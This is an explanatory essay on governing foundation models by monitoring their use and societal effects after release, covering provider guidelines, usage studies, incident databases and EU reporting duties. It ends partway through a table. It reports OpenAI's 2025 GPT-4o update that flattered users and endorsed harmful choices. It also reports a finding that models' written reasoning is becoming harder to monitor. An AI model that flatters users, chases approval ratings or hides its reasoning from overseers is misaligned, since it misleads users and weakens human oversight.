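# Proposals to Govern AI by Monitoring Its Effects on Society After Release

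## What the proposals say and why they find testing before release insufficient

Post-deployment monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means collecting and analysing information on how people use an AI system after its release and what effects it has. Its advocates want governments and companies to base more of their decisions on this information. Most of their proposals deal with foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that developers use to build many applications. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4 powered both the chatbot ChatGPT and other companies' products, such as the language-learning app Duolingo Max.

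The usual way to judge a foundation model's safety is pre-release assessment, which covers any test or forecast of its risks made before users get access. Evaluators mostly use benchmarking, in which they compare models' scores on a standard set of questions, and red teaming, in which they attack a model as a malicious user would to find its weak points. Both methods examine the model's outputs. Advocates of monitoring worry more about societal impact, meaning effects on groups, institutions or the economy rather than faults in single outputs. For example, recruitment software that ranks one applicant wrongly has produced a faulty output. But if a few models screen applications for most large employers, and all of them mark down the same kinds of names, a whole group of people loses access to work, which no single ranking would show.

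Whittlestone and Clark made an early proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), urging governments to build the capacity to measure both the capabilities and the impacts of AI systems. The fuller proposals date from 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had introduced foundation models to the general public.

### Guidelines for model providers

Partnership on AI (2023), a non-profit community of academic, civil society, industry and media organisations, released a draft of *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment in London on 24 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Experts from Meta, Microsoft and other companies helped develop it. The guidance addresses model providers, meaning organisations that train foundation models and make them available to others. Of its 22 voluntary guidelines, five cover research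 and development, six cover the period before release and four cover the period after it. The other seven concern society and apply throughout the model's life. They include measuring environmental impact and disclosing severe risks to the labour market.

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* applies more of its 22 guidelines to models that are more capable or more widely available. On its website, a provider first picks one of three levels of capability. A music generator belongs to the lowest, an ordinary chatbot to the middle one, and a model that clearly surpasses the state of the art to the highest, "frontier". The provider then picks a type of release, which can be open, restricted to a hosted service, closed, or for research only. All 22 guidelines apply only to frontier models with restricted access, because Partnership on AI advises providers not to release frontier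 models openly until they have shown that their safeguards work. It recommends staged release for these models, which means giving a model first to a limited group and widening access as evidence comes in.

In November 2024, Partnership on AI published an expanded checklist, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It divides most guidelines into baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further. For frontier models with restricted access, guidelines 12 to 15 cover the period after release.

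| Guideline | Baseline practices | Recommended practices |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Monitor deployed systems | Watch performance, fairness, unintended uses, misuse and risks from combining the model with others. Set up a process for responding, which may include notifying partners and restricting or retiring the model. | Be open about the monitoring while protecting users' privacy. Assess the model's real-world impact, for example with outside researchers. Work on shared methods with others. |
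| 13. Report incidents | Give staff and outsiders secure channels for reporting safety incidents. Notify regulators and partners of critical ones. | Ask outsiders for feedback on the process. Contribute anonymised data to shared incident tracking. |
| 14. Plan decommissioning | Set criteria for restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending it for repair or retiring it for good. | Keep watching retired models for downstream effects and security holes. |
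| 15. Report transparently | Join initiatives that work on common reporting standards. | Publish periodic reports with aggregate data on usage and policy violations. |

Societal impact appears mostly in the right-hand column. The one-line summary of guideline 12 lists it as something to identify and address, but a provider can meet that guideline's baseline by monitoring only for poor performance, unfairness and misuse. A provider can also meet the baseline of guideline 15 without publishing any figures on how people use its model.

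Monitoring is harder when a model's weights are released openly, because anyone can download them and run the model outside the provider's view. For open models with a narrow purpose, Partnership on AI therefore suggests only light monitoring, such as reading user comments in online forums, and lists even that as a recommended practice. It also notes that a developer who has released a model's weights can no longer shut down systems that others build with them. As a model becomes more widely available, its provider has more guidelines to follow but is less able to carry out those on monitoring and withdrawal. After the public comments, Partnership on AI extended its guidance to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them.

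### What tests before release miss

Partnership on AI gives few reasons why tests fall short. *Under the radar?* gives a much fuller account. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, published it in July 2024, when governments had begun to make rules on testing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and Britain and the United States had obtained voluntary commitments from large AI companies to let outsiders test their models.

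The institute reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts: four from companies that develop foundation models, four from independent evaluation organisations and eight from academia and civil society. Its summary dates the interviews to between January and April 2024, but its methodology chapter dates them to between December 2023 and February 2024. A group this small can show which problems practitioners see, but it can't reliably show how common each problem is.

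Many interviewees thought test scores are a poor guide to harm in use, both for bias and for help with chemical or biological weapons. If a new model scores higher on a weapons test, evaluators cannot reliably tell how much the risk has changed. The institute also cites work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showing that a language model can react to a dialect with covert racial prejudice that tests for explicit racism may miss. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees thought an evaluation can indicate that a model is unsafe but cannot prove it safe.

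The generality of foundation models also makes safety testing harder, because an evaluator needs to know what a model is for and the provider cannot define all its uses. One academic called trying to foresee everything that might go wrong "an intractable problem". A test that finds a failure still gives only a lower bound on the risk, because users may discover more sophisticated ways to exploit the same weakness. One independent evaluator proposed testing each application for what can go wrong there, and considered it an oddity of machine learning to test a model for all purposes at once.

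Accurate test results can also stop applying when a model is changed after testing. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a specialised dataset, can easily override the safety mechanisms that the provider built in, and evaluators find its effects hard to predict. A company that fine-tunes a tested model for its own product may therefore be using a version that nobody has tested.

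Systemic risks arise when models interact with large systems such as the economy or a culture. Interviewees thought it difficult or impossible to evaluate these risks in advance, because nobody can rebuild systems of that size in a test environment. Existing forecasts are narrower. For example, Eloundou and colleagues (2023), whose method the institute describes, rated the tasks of more than 1,000 US occupations by whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half. Such ratings identify jobs that a model could change, but not whether employers will then reduce staff, lower wages or expect more work, which depends on later decisions. Some evaluations also estimate the energy used to train a model, but answering users' requests can account for most of its energy consumption, and the amount depends on how many people use the model and how often.

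The Ada Lovelace Institute also notes that tests are expensive, that outside evaluators struggle to get access to models and data, that developers may train a model on the test questions, and that the communities most exposed to AI seldom help design the tests. Money or legislation could fix much of this, so these problems are reasons for better tests and support monitoring after release only indirectly.

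The interviewees disagreed about whether the deeper problems could be solved. The institute's notes list six who doubted that anyone would ever define meaningful tests and risk thresholds, especially outside narrow uses, and three who thought it hard but achievable with enough research and the right procedures. One interviewee appears in both lists. Some of the more hopeful interviewees pointed to advances in deep learning theory, which might explain how test results carry over to effects in use. The institute said it was confident that researchers, companies and governments can overcome many of the challenges. It asked funders to support basic research on evaluation, and asked policymakers to specify what they need to learn from tests and to combine testing with incident reporting and monitoring. Improving tests also requires monitoring, because researchers can learn whether a test predicts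 harm only by comparing its scores with what later happened in use.

### Linked information for governments

In *Safe beyond sale*, published a month before *Under the radar?*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) discussed information that tests cannot supply. They wrote that in most cases governments do not know whether their courts and utility companies use AI, and do not track how AI changes elections or the media.

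In October they developed the idea with a third author. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that risks ultimately come from real use and depend on how AI systems interact with people and society. A model that gains access to other tools, for example, can acquire abilities that nobody predicted. They divide the information that governments need into three kinds:

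- Model integration and usage information covers which companies build a model into their products and which industries take up those products. Model hosts, the companies that run models on their servers, usually hold it.
- Application usage information covers how people use a particular application in context. It comes from activity logs, user feedback and field tests, and application developers usually hold it.
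- Impact and incident information covers effects on society as well as incidents, in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and near-misses, in which it almost does. Sources include incident reports, surveys of affected people and statistics on jobs and incomes.

Monitoring is "interconnected", in their term, when analysts link different kinds of information to get a more accurate picture of a risk, and then link the result to a specific remedy. In the recruitment case, complaints from rejected applicants would at first look like separate incidents at separate firms. Application data would show that all these firms let AI rank CVs, and integration data would show that their software runs on the same few models. Analysts would see a common cause only after linking all three, and could then consider remedies such as a correction to the models or a rule for hiring software.

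Linked data alone do not show what caused an outcome. Stein and colleagues suggest, among other things, comparing regions' economic outcomes with their use of AI. Regions that adopt AI early may already have been richer or had different industries, and in a simple comparison the effects of those differences would look like effects of AI.

The proposal addresses governments because the information needed for monitoring is scattered. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models, hosts them and runs the application, but Mistral's large model reaches customers through Microsoft's servers. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no central record. Companies have little incentive to share what they know, and outside researchers often have only public sources. Governments can compel disclosure, act as a neutral party and pay for follow-up.

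This leads to four recommendations for governments and their AI safety institutes. The first is to prioritise reporting of incidents causally linked to AI use, which governments could start cheaply by collecting cases from public sources. The second is to gather information through a combination of voluntary cooperation, legal duties and independent research. The third is to request a first set of data from companies, such as usage by sector, and to employ people who can analyse it. The fourth is to support techniques that make AI more visible, including watermarks in AI-generated content and identifiers for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

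Stein and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Users include personal information in their prompts, companies consider data on their markets confidential, and criminals could learn from detailed records of misuse. If companies share data voluntarily, the data may also be skewed, because some companies will provide much more than others.

### What the shared argument establishes

The three texts differ in audience and in how much they argue, but one can put their common reasoning as four premises:

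1. The harm that a foundation model does to society depends on who uses it, for what and with which other tools, as well as on the model itself.
2. Nobody can list those uses before release, and others can alter the model afterwards.
3. Some effects appear only when very many people use a model, and no test can reproduce an economy or an electorate.
4. Governments and providers need to know about such harms in order to choose and adjust safeguards.

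Assessment before release therefore leaves out something that governance needs, so governments and providers should also gather evidence from real use. The generality of the models and the evidence on fine-tuning support the first two premises well. The third rests more on expert judgement than on demonstration, though it is hard to see how anyone could refute it in a laboratory.

Testing before release can still be useful, because some dangers depend largely on what a model can do. If evaluators find that a model gives workable help with a biological weapon, the provider has a reason to withhold it or add safeguards, however else people might have used it. Tests can reveal such dangers, though they cannot prove that a model has none. All three texts accept that such testing is useful. Partnership on AI has more guidelines for the period before release than after it, the Ada Lovelace Institute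 wants governments to invest in evaluation, and Stein and colleagues claim only that information from before release cannot fully predict what happens afterward.

The argument also does not establish that monitoring can fill the gap. For that, the people monitoring would have to notice the harms that tests miss, and notice them early enough to act. Stein and Dunlop concede that uncertainty about AI's risks can make it unclear what to measure. If test designers don't know which harms to look for, the people monitoring may not know which data to collect.

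### Reporting on social impact since 2023

Evidence from 2025 suggests that providers have not begun to disclose more. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by third parties. They graded the sources on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. A 0 meant that a source reported no evaluation, and a 3 meant that it gave enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

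Part of that gap arises because the researchers found third-party studies by searching for evaluations of these topics. Nearly every such study therefore contained something relevant, whereas a developer's report scored zero for each topic it omitted. The trend among developers' reports is stronger evidence. Average detail on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Detail on bias declined less evenly, from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some of these quarters include only four models, so the averages depend heavily on which companies released one. Comparisons within a company avoid this problem and also show a decline. Meta reported on bias in detail up to its Llama 2 model, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

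Reuel and colleagues graded how much detail a report gave, not the quality of the evaluation behind it. Their post-release sources are mainly further tests of models, such as academic studies and leaderboards, rather than observations of people using the models. The study has no figures for effects on inequality, trust and the concentration of authority, for which monitoring seems most necessary. It excluded these effects because they depend on how people deploy a model.

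It partly explains the silence. In September 2025, the researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental data to avoid looking bad. A third remark was that evaluations of social impact often go ahead only if they help sell the product, directly affect business figures or meet a demand from regulators.

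## How AI use and its effects on society are measured

Even a provider that published everything it knew could describe only part of its model's effects on society, because other companies and the public hold the rest of the information. For example, an employer might buy CV-ranking software from a small firm that runs another company's foundation model on a cloud company's servers.

### Who knows what

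Suppose a recruiter ranks CVs with a software firm's product, which runs on an AI model hosted by a cloud company. The cloud company processes every request, so it can count them and tell which customers and regions they come from. But application developers and users often expect it not to look at the content of requests, as Stein and colleagues note, and a request to rank ten CVs doesn't show who got the job. The software firm knows what its product is for and how recruiters use it, but knows nothing about rival products that run on the same model. The recruiter knows whether she followed the ranking. The rejected applicant knows the outcome but may not know that software was involved. None of them can see the pattern across employers. The provider that trained the model may know even less if it doesn't host the model itself.

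Running an open-weight model can still leave a record of its use. If an application developer rents servers from Amazon or Google to run the model, that company processes the requests, and officials could ask it for its data.

Stein and colleagues list data that governments could start by requesting. Five of their examples show what officials could learn and what might go wrong:

| Data | Use | Drawback |
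|---|---|---|
| Usage by sector, such as the volume of requests per industry | Find critical industries that rely too heavily on AI or on a few suppliers | May show competitors where there are gaps in the market |
| Usage by region | Compare AI use with economic outcomes | May show competitors which regions to enter |
| Intended use of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Direct regulators to the most common uses | May show competitors which products to build |
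| Anonymised chat logs from users who consent | Study over-reliance, failed safeguards and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear | Threatens privacy, and users who know they are sharing their chats are not a typical sample |
| Misuse statistics, such as refused requests and closed accounts | Measure how much misuse occurs and how well safeguards work | May help attackers, and gives companies a reason to detect less |

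Misuse statistics are especially hard to interpret. If a provider closes fewer accounts for misuse than it did the year before, misuse may have fallen, or the provider may have searched less thoroughly. Officials would need to know how providers search for misuse before they could compare two years or two companies.

Some of this information is available without the companies' help. The US Census Bureau, for example, surveys businesses about their use of AI. A survey gives less detail than a host's records, but it can cover customers of every provider. Stein and colleagues accept that a survey may be enough for a coarse figure such as the number of users.

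They also hoped to link incidents to logs of the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before answering. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming less reliable as a source, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what they write.

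### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

Chat logs reveal the most about how people use an application, but they are also the most private. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a tool named Clio to analyse conversations without its staff reading them, and later renamed it Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it works as follows:

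1. The tool draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers a list of questions that researchers have written, such as what task the user is working on.
3. If a question asks for a number or a choice between categories, the tool counts the answers. If a question is open, the tool turns each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are similar.
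4. Claude writes a name and a short description for each group.
5. The tool drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, or merges them into larger ones.
6. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

Thousands of requests to improve a CV, for instance, might become a single line about help with job applications, followed by a number.

This method partly solves the problem of not knowing what to look for, because grouping can reveal topics that nobody expected. But researchers still have to write the questions, and a badly worded one can produce false results. If they ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even where there was none. It may also describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The instructions for naming groups make this worse, because they favour clear descriptions of harm so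 that the tool misses fewer real cases.

When Anthropic checked the tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. The check covered only conversation topics, not judgements about how Claude behaved or how users felt, which are harder to make and matter more for studying harm. Two runs on the same conversations also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore warns researchers not to use the groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed categories instead.

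Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

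The groups were free to publish results that embarrassed Anthropic. But Anthropic had chosen groups it already knew and had the final say on which data they received. It altered or withheld less than 5% of the categories in each study, mainly those describing how users got around its safeguards.

The pilot also showed that strict privacy makes mistakes harder to find. The researchers could not read the conversations behind a surprising result, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's. Anthropic discarded all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had distorted them.

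To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the three groups' data. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. Google is working on a more formal guarantee. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that combines language models with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published results barely depend on any one person's data.

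These tools address the privacy objection well when many people use AI in the same way. They are less useful for rare events, because a high minimum group size removes small groups and noise distorts small numbers most. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a few dozen people, such a summary could easily omit it.

### What the usage studies found

AI providers publish the largest public studies of AI use. Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude and what that may mean for the economy. Each earlier edition used a sample of conversations from seven days. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled continuously and recorded what each conversation produced.

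About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. They most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). People delegated more in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than in ordinary chats. A typical blog post took 13 exchanges in chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage data to their survey answers. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more hopeful than others about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic could not rule out that people who already like AI delegate more, so this does not show that delegation helps workers.

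The survey also shows that usage data reveal little about who the users are. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for other kinds of work. An official who inferred occupations from tasks would therefore miss most managers. The survey's respondents do not represent the workforce. Only 12% were women, and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees.

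*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), OpenAI's study of its own chatbot, used automated classifiers on a representative sample of conversations from consumer accounts. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in the year to mid-2025. Practical guidance, searches for information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for only a small share.

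The two companies counted different things at different times, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that ChatGPT has more personal use than Claude, and that a government with data from only one company could misjudge how the public uses AI.

Combining the two datasets would still leave large gaps. They do not cover people who use other providers' models or run open-weight models privately. Data from business customers are often missing too. Anthropic's pilot excluded its Team and Enterprise plans and companies that connect their own software to Claude, as the maker of a recruitment product normally would. Usage data also omit people who are affected by AI but do not use it, such as the rejected applicant.

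### From usage to effects

Even complete usage data would not show how AI had affected society. If employers send a million requests to draft job advertisements, they may be hiring more people, or hiring the same number with a smaller personnel department. Anthropic expects Claude's economic impact to appear in employment and productivity statistics as much as in its own logs.

To connect the two kinds of data, an analyst can use a method that economists call difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that uses AI heavily with the change in a group that uses it little:

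Estimated effect = (H₂ − H₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

H₁ and H₂ are employment in high-use regions before and after AI spread, and L₁ and L₂ are employment in low-use regions at the same times. In an invented example, an employment index falls from 100 to 94 in high-use regions and from 100 to 98 in low-use regions:

(94 − 100) − (98 − 100) = −6 − (−2) = −4

Jobs fell across the country, so the analyst subtracts the 2-point fall in low-use regions and attributes only the remaining 4 points to heavier AI use.

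Attributing all 4 points to AI is correct only if employment in both groups would have followed the same trend without it. The analyst can check whether the trends matched in earlier years, but cannot observe what would have happened without AI. If regions with high AI use have many software companies, and higher interest rates hit those companies hardest, then interest rates caused some of the 4 points.

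Effects that cross regional borders cause a further error. A translation agency in a high-use region might use AI to win customers from an agency in a low-use region, which then lays off staff. The formula treats these AI-caused job losses as part of the general decline, so it understates the harm. The usage data can also miss companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, which makes their region look like a low-use one when it is not.

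Official statistics have tracked employment for many years, but there is no comparable index for trust in the news or the fairness of elections, and many things besides AI influence both. In a 2025 progress report for Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya accept that tracing an effect to a particular model may be impossible. They suggest following indicators of labour, the environment and AI-generated content to spot emerging patterns. A government can use such indicators to decide where to investigate, but not to prove that AI caused a pattern.

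### How much providers disclose

In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya assessed four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on societal effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They found that providers collect some of this information but generally do not publish it, even in aggregate.

Researchers have identified five obstacles to documenting AI's effects on society. There are no agreed standards, so each company can argue that documenting effects is someone else's job. Privacy rules and contracts prevent companies from combining their data. Disclosure can expose trade secrets or create legal problems. Nobody has built the databases and reporting structures needed to bring the information together. With open models, the information is scattered among many users and developers.

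A year later, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 sources on 13 providers. It rated the leading companies' progress as "significant" on sharing usage information and "moderate" on the other three practices. For the remaining companies, the report's web page rates progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Partnership on AI concluded that the public knows more than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs, but doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur. For example, providers report sexual abuse images of children, but the extent of other misuse remains unknown.

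The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Usage and impact were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from the new method. Comparing the same company's disclosures across years is more reliable, and it shows that some companies stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Both assessments can be right, because a few leading companies can publish much more about usage while the average company reveals little.

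Stein and colleagues argue that publishing some usage figures could encourage useful competition, even where companies object that the figures are commercially sensitive. Companies could also report confidentially to a statistics office. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 allows it to compel businesses to answer surveys.

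Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments have promised full confidentiality for safety monitoring. Partnership on AI adds that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust. An office that received detailed figures in confidence and published the totals would partly address both concerns. Outsiders could follow the main trends but could not check the office's calculations.

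Even with better access, researchers would still need to work out how to measure effects. Rao, Keller and colleagues studied this problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. They held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They concluded that validated methods, best practices and even common terms are still at an early stage. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, from field studies to incident monitoring.

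Rao and colleagues include large-scale impacts among their six categories of monitoring, and one challenge they list is the lack of measures for benefits to people. But they limit their study to AI systems and what interacts directly with them, leaving out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of models. Better monitoring methods within this scope could help a hospital notice that its diagnostic software has become less accurate. To learn whether such software has changed how many radiologists hospitals employ, a government would also need employment statistics and a comparison like the one between regions.

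## How incidents are reported and faults corrected

Incident reporting starts with a single event, such as a chatbot advising a patient to stop taking a medicine, and is meant to get the fault corrected, whereas usage data and employment statistics show patterns across many people.

### From harm to remedy

Five things have to happen before a report can make an AI system safer. Suppose again that recruitment software marks down applicants with certain names.

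1. Someone notices the harm, although a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked her.
2. Someone reports it. The applicant may not know where to complain. The recruiter and the software firm know more, but may fear a lawsuit.
3. An investigator finds the cause. The fault could lie in the model, in the software firm's instructions to it or in how the recruiter uses the ranking, and three companies hold the records. The provider may also have replaced the model by then.
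4. Someone with authority orders a remedy. The software firm can change its instructions, but only the provider can retrain the model. If the weights are open, the provider cannot recall the copies.
5. Someone checks the result, for example by running the same CVs again under different names. The company that made the correction has little incentive to look for signs that it failed.

If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of harms would lead to a correction that someone had checked (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

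Stein and colleagues advise governments to design incident reporting around a clear goal, usually either learning or accountability. An organisation trying to learn from incidents wants as many reports as possible, including reports of near-misses, and people report more freely if they don't expect punishment. American pilots, for instance, can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. To hold anyone accountable, an authority needs names, evidence, deadlines and fines, all of which give people reasons not to report.

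The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents as both an early warning system and a way to hold providers responsible. A provider that warns the authorities early may therefore also be giving them evidence against itself.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the case.

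Before release, OpenAI tested the update with questions and safety evaluations, had experts talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Results on the test questions looked generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

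Users quickly noticed a problem with ChatGPT. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes complaints that the chatbot had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and had endorsed conspiracy theories. So many people posted about the same problem that it was hard to miss.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the rollback for free users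 finished the night before 29 April, with paying users due to follow later that day. Some people therefore had the faulty model for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted the same week, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The company initially attributed the problem to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal probably rewarded flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes also weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

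OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to offer a trial phase for volunteers, give more weight to expert testers and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update, so users had to notice the change themselves.

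Advocates of monitoring can cite this case as a harm that users found after tests had missed it. But OpenAI knew of the risk and could have tested for it, so the case does not show that testing cannot find such faults. The A/B test also complicates the advocates' argument, because it was evidence from real use and it favoured the faulty version. It measured whether people liked the answers, which was a poor guide here to whether the answers were good for them.

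Correction was also easier here than it will often be, because OpenAI had trained the model, hosted it and run the application, and could return to an earlier version. The fault affected users of all kinds and produced entertaining screenshots. The last step was the weakest, since neither post reports how sycophantic the model was before and after the rollback or mentions an outside check.

### Counting incidents from the news

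Researchers learn of most publicly known incidents through databases built from news reports. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses two of them. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Human editors review each submission, which makes the records more reliable but slower to appear, and coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The other database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects news reports automatically in many languages and finds far more incidents. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

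These numbers do not show that AI has become more harmful per use, because a count of recorded incidents depends on three things:

Recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

In an invented example, people use AI 100 million times in the first year, with 10 harms per million uses, and journalists cover a tenth of the harms, so the database gains 100 incidents. In the second year, use doubles, harms fall to 8 per million uses and journalists cover 15% of them. The database now gains 240 incidents, even though each use has become safer. Recorded incidents rose by 140%, while total harms rose by 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600.

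Databases also count very different events as one incident each, so a single fraudulent video can count as much as software that thousands of employers use. Partnership on AI's conclusion that nobody knows how often serious harms occur therefore still holds, even with two growing databases.

Surveying organisations directly avoids relying on journalists to report incidents. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, though not in China, whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said yes. Among those organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. The survey misses incidents that organisations did not notice or were unwilling to admit.

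Companies can voluntarily disclose details that journalists lack, as OpenAI did when it described its training signals. But OpenAI published that account after the complaints had become widespread. A company that finds a fault before anyone else has less reason to describe it publicly, so voluntary reports are a poor basis for comparing companies.

### Pooling individual complaints

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting to catch problems that would never make the news. People affected by a particular AI system report their bad experiences to an administrator, which could be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator. Because a single bad experience may be a fluke, the administrator combines reports over time to see how the system behaves, and acts if a pattern of similar reports suggests a fault.

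The proposed reporting of AI incidents is modeled on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which officials compare how often people report a condition with how often it normally occurs. If reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, were unusually frequent, officials would investigate the vaccine. Similarly, doctors in a hospital could report errors by an AI tool that writes up their consultations. If the reports showed that the tool often mixes up medicines that have a fixed schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and inform the developer.

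Existing databases collect separate news events about any AI system, so adding them up reveals little about a particular one. Anthropic's summarising tool groups conversations of all sorts, whether or not the user thought something had gone wrong. Complaints add the judgement of the people affected, including those who never used the system. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that collects such complaints about AI.

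The complaints would still be difficult to interpret. In another of their examples, a non-profit collects complaints about a bank's lending algorithm. Suppose Black applicants make up 10% of applicants but 30% of complainants. They then complain at nearly four times the rate of everyone else, which could mean that the algorithm treats them worse or that they are more willing to report unfair treatment. The non-profit could use this result as a reason to seek the bank's lending records, but not as proof of discrimination. It would also need to know how many people in each group had applied. The scheme also depends on people knowing which system affected them.

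People already use social media to report faults informally, but the problems that make popular posts get more attention. Dai and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's flattery of users was easy to demonstrate and often funny, whereas a fault that affects a small group may be neither.

### What the law requires

Europe and California now require some companies to report incidents whether or not anyone has complained. Three duties matter most:

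| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
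| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
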